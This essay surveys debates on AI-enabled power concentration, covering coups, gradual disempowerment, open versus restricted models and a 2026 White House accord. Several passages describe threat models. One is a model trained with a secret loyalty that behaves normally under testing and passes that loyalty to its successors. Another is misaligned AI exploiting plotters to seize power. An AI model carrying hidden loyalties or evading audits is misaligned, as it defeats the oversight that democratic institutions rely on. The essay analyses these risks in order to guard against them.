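Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep the ministries running and most other people to keep going to work, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could replace these people and so remove the chance of refusal. A handful of people, or even one, could then take over an established democracy.

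"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three risk factors. The first is open loyalty to a leader. A president or general could replace human staff with AI systems that follow only that leader's orders, leaving nobody in the chain of command to object. The second is secret loyalty. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them while behaving normally in every test, and an army could later build the model into its drones. If the model also helps develop its successors, it can pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government have sole use of AI that beats human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

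To reduce these risks, AI companies should set and enforce rules against helping with a coup, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's system can't give someone control of a whole army.

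The argument is weakest on physical force. Software can replace planners long before it can replace battalions, so a plotter will still need soldiers until armies automate much of their fighting. But hacking and persuasion don't require an army, and rules for automated weapons would be easier to write before generals depend on them.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They think economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because these systems need people. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Workers earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want. If AI does most of the work, less money reaches workers, and companies have less reason to cater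 to them.

States, too, have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly why states came to offer schooling and the vote. They apply the same reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruined its believers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden onto politics. People would rely on the state for money just as it stopped needing their taxes. They point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can keep the loyalty of elites and the army while neglecting everyone else. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, though it also still taxes its workers and relies on them.

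*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and a similar scenario for leaving out mechanisms. The criticism has some force, because Kulveit and colleagues explain well why companies and governments would want to replace people, but less well why voters would let them go so far. They answer that power in one area can be used to gain power in others, as when tobacco companies used their money for decades to sway governments and public opinion. But many governments eventually restricted tobacco. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

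### What the two camps share

If alignment succeeds, a general's drones will do what the general wants, which might be to surround parliament. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant remarked drily that a successful coup of this kind would be evidence that alignment was working, since the AI had handed power back to the person who asked for it. The participant also thought that plotters would make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily use other people to monitor them.

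Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people could lose influence even if every AI system followed its instructions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought paper, rejects the view that everything depends on solving alignment. Whom AI serves is therefore a separate question from alignment, and the Resistance AI organisers were asking it in 2020.

Some of the people also overlap. The workshop's site lists as an organiser Micah Carroll, then a doctoral student of the AI safety researcher Anca Dragan at Berkeley. Kalluri held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Another organiser, Marie-Therese Png, had worked with Google DeepMind on aligning AI with the values of different cultures. Gontijo Lopes later received credit for work in an OpenAI group with "alignment" in its name. These ties show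 that the two camps were in contact, but not that they agreed. Four cruxes remain, which are points where a change of mind would change the conclusion.

### Is the harm already here?

The Resistance AI organisers described a shift of power that they thought was well under way in 2020. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with AI that surpasses human experts at the skills needed for a coup. Kulveit and colleagues focus on a process that is mostly still to come.

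The evidence supports the organisers' view of who owns the means of building AI. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, from July 2026, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of that year. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

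However, a large market share is different from power over people. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates the development of AI, the supply of AI services, and control over what people do with them. It finds that development and supply are increasingly concentrated. It finds control more diffuse because so many users decide how to apply the technology, which is a fair description of chatbots but not of police face scans.

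In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Good employment figures and high wages today would therefore fit both their theory and the view that nothing is wrong. They propose more direct measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. A good test of the organisers' claim would be to compare how often people manage to overturn an institution's decisions about them before and after it adopts AI.

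Both claims could be true. When police arrest a man because of a false facial recognition match, he is harmed whatever happens to democracy later. The practical conflict is over money and attention, and the size of the possible loss matters as much as its date. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at 5% might still rank it above facial recognition because a coup could be permanent, while someone who finds such estimates worthless will give priority to the people already being wrongly arrested.

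### Broken rules or ordinary business?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to prevent coups, in which people illegally evade the courts, the legislature and the chain of command. Critics of the industry are often more troubled by legal conduct, including much that is normal for large companies. For example, Myers West wrote in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024) that a handful of firms control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour needed to build AI at scale, and have also set its direction.

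Kulveit and colleagues come from alignment research but mostly side with the critics on this point. Their argument doesn't require a malicious actor, since companies already lobby against rules that would cost them money and states already race one another. They also take seriously the possibility that no small group ends up in charge, because people hand so much work to AI systems that nobody can oversee it.

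*Gradual Disempowerment* differs from the critics in its view of the present. It holds that today's economies and states broadly give people what they want, though it takes no position on whether these systems are ethical or just. The Resistance AI organisers were speaking of marginalised communities, many of whom could reasonably doubt that the state was ever responsive to them. The paper also mostly treats humanity as a single group, whereas the organisers cared about who has power over whom within it.

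Comparing governments that rely heavily on AI but still have working courts and elections would help show whether guarding against illegal seizures of power is most of what's needed. It would be if those governments stayed responsive to residents, but if they became less responsive without breaking any law, safeguards against coups would miss the main danger. The South Wales figures on whom officers choose to scan show a small example of a problem that such safeguards weren't designed to catch.

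### Safeguards or a transfer of control?

The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* depend on companies, auditors and governments, some of whose leaders are the people those remedies are meant to restrain. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model could hire a lenient auditor. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's best protection against this is to distribute access and use multiple suppliers. This transfers control to rival companies and other branches of government, but it would not protect a person on a police watchlist, because a model that refuses every order to overthrow the government can still match faces for the police.

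Under community control, residents who could veto police cameras would have real power over a system that affects them, which is more than consultation usually provides. But they would struggle to find a secret loyalty in a military model, since that takes privileged access and rare skills. Someone would also have to speak for the community, a role that Queer in AI has declined.

A country could adopt both kinds of remedy, and for most systems they wouldn't conflict. They would conflict over secrecy, because developers protect their most capable models by limiting who can inspect them, and a community that can't inspect a system has to trust someone else's account of what it does.

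The useful evidence would be cases where a safeguard or a community stopped someone from using AI as they had planned. An outside auditor stopping a company's launch against its wishes, or a company executive trying and failing to get round a model's rules, would strengthen the case for safeguards. A community vetoing a system and enforcing that veto would strengthen the case for transferring control, especially if the operator had wanted to carry on.

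### Does restricting powerful AI spread power or concentrate it?

Sayash Kapoor, who helped organise the Resistance AI workshop, has since become one of the best-known opponents of restricting AI to a few vetted actors. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They accept that people will misuse AI, and they worry more about people using it to exploit others or undermine democracy than about a hypothetical superintelligence. They think putting AI under central control to guard against superintelligence would make those abuses worse. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan tells his audience to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

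The two develop the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call restriction "nonproliferation", after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort was costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI requires nothing so scarce, since the basic techniques are public and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license new models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit how researchers move between countries. They argue that new technologies would bring new demands for restriction, and that the emergency powers would become permanent.

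Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. Their main example is software that finds security flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but defenders have gained more from them than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, the equivalent would be stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. They admit that schools and hospitals are poorly defended, that the transition won't be smooth, and that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

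The hardest question for their position is how much a lead of a few months is worth. Three months hardly matter if AI changes society over decades. But if AI can speed up its own development, three months at the right moment could let one group pull far ahead, and it might then be worth restricting access to keep a reckless group from doing so. The vetted group that kept access would have the same lead, however, and *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about this kind of exclusive access. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that a monopoly is dangerous, but would share the most capable systems among several parties rather than release them to everyone.

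Releasing models to everyone wouldn't give everyone equal influence. Suppose all AI developers and users had the same model, and their influence depended on how many copies they could run. Three companies with two-thirds of the computing capacity could run twice as many copies as the rest of the world combined. They rent out much of that capacity, but they set the terms.

Views on concentrated power also don't divide neatly by camp. Konwinski (2026), an entrepreneur, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that an institution controlling access to the best AI begins to see itself as the technology's governor. This resembles the Resistance AI complaint about companies, though it comes from within the industry. On the other side, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, observes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open models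 rather than campaigning against them. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, allows that their policies may be right for the opposite reason: AI is so abnormal that the West must not slow its own defences and must keep control of the technology's direction. That argument for openness would do little to reassure critics of concentrated power.

The most helpful evidence here would be the gap between the best closed and open models, and the balance between attack and defence. The gap shows how long a restriction can last, and it is currently a few months, which favours Kapoor and Narayanan. The balance shows what society gains from the delay. A three-month restriction would be worthwhile if hospitals used the time to fix their software, but if they did nothing, it would only give the vetted companies a head start.

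### The accord and the November dispute

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies voluntarily committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

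*AI-Enabled Coups* implies that outside audits are useful if the auditors look for secret loyalties and have enough access to find them. The timetable is discouraging because the companies must hire auditors by 31 December, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due, according to Reuters ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", December 2026). Company controls also do little about a head of government who wants obedient AI, which is the first risk factor listed in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three companies with the most computing capacity, are not among the signatories.

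The Resistance AI argument implies a more basic complaint, that a president and six companies settled the terms and no affected community signed. Kapoor and Narayanan's reasoning suggests a milder verdict, because they list auditing among the measures that people on both sides of the debate support, and a voluntary audit doesn't restrict who can use AI. But the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding rule would be harder for the six companies to ignore, but if it covered every developer, compliance costs would burden small ones most.

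In November, AI industry leaders disagreed over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios (November 2026), in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge. Newsweek (November 2026), in "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI", reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

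The distinction is sensible for a single decision, but *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that it will hold across thousands. An official who lets AI draft a regulation has delegated a task. If every official does this, and AI also advises the ministers who approve the drafts, AI is doing much of the governing without anyone having decided that it should.

Keeping humans in charge is also a weaker promise than it sounds, because a dictator who took power with an army of obedient machines would fulfill it, and so would a police force that scanned every face in a city. The coups report and the Resistance AI text both lead to the question of which humans Altman, Wang and Amodei mean.
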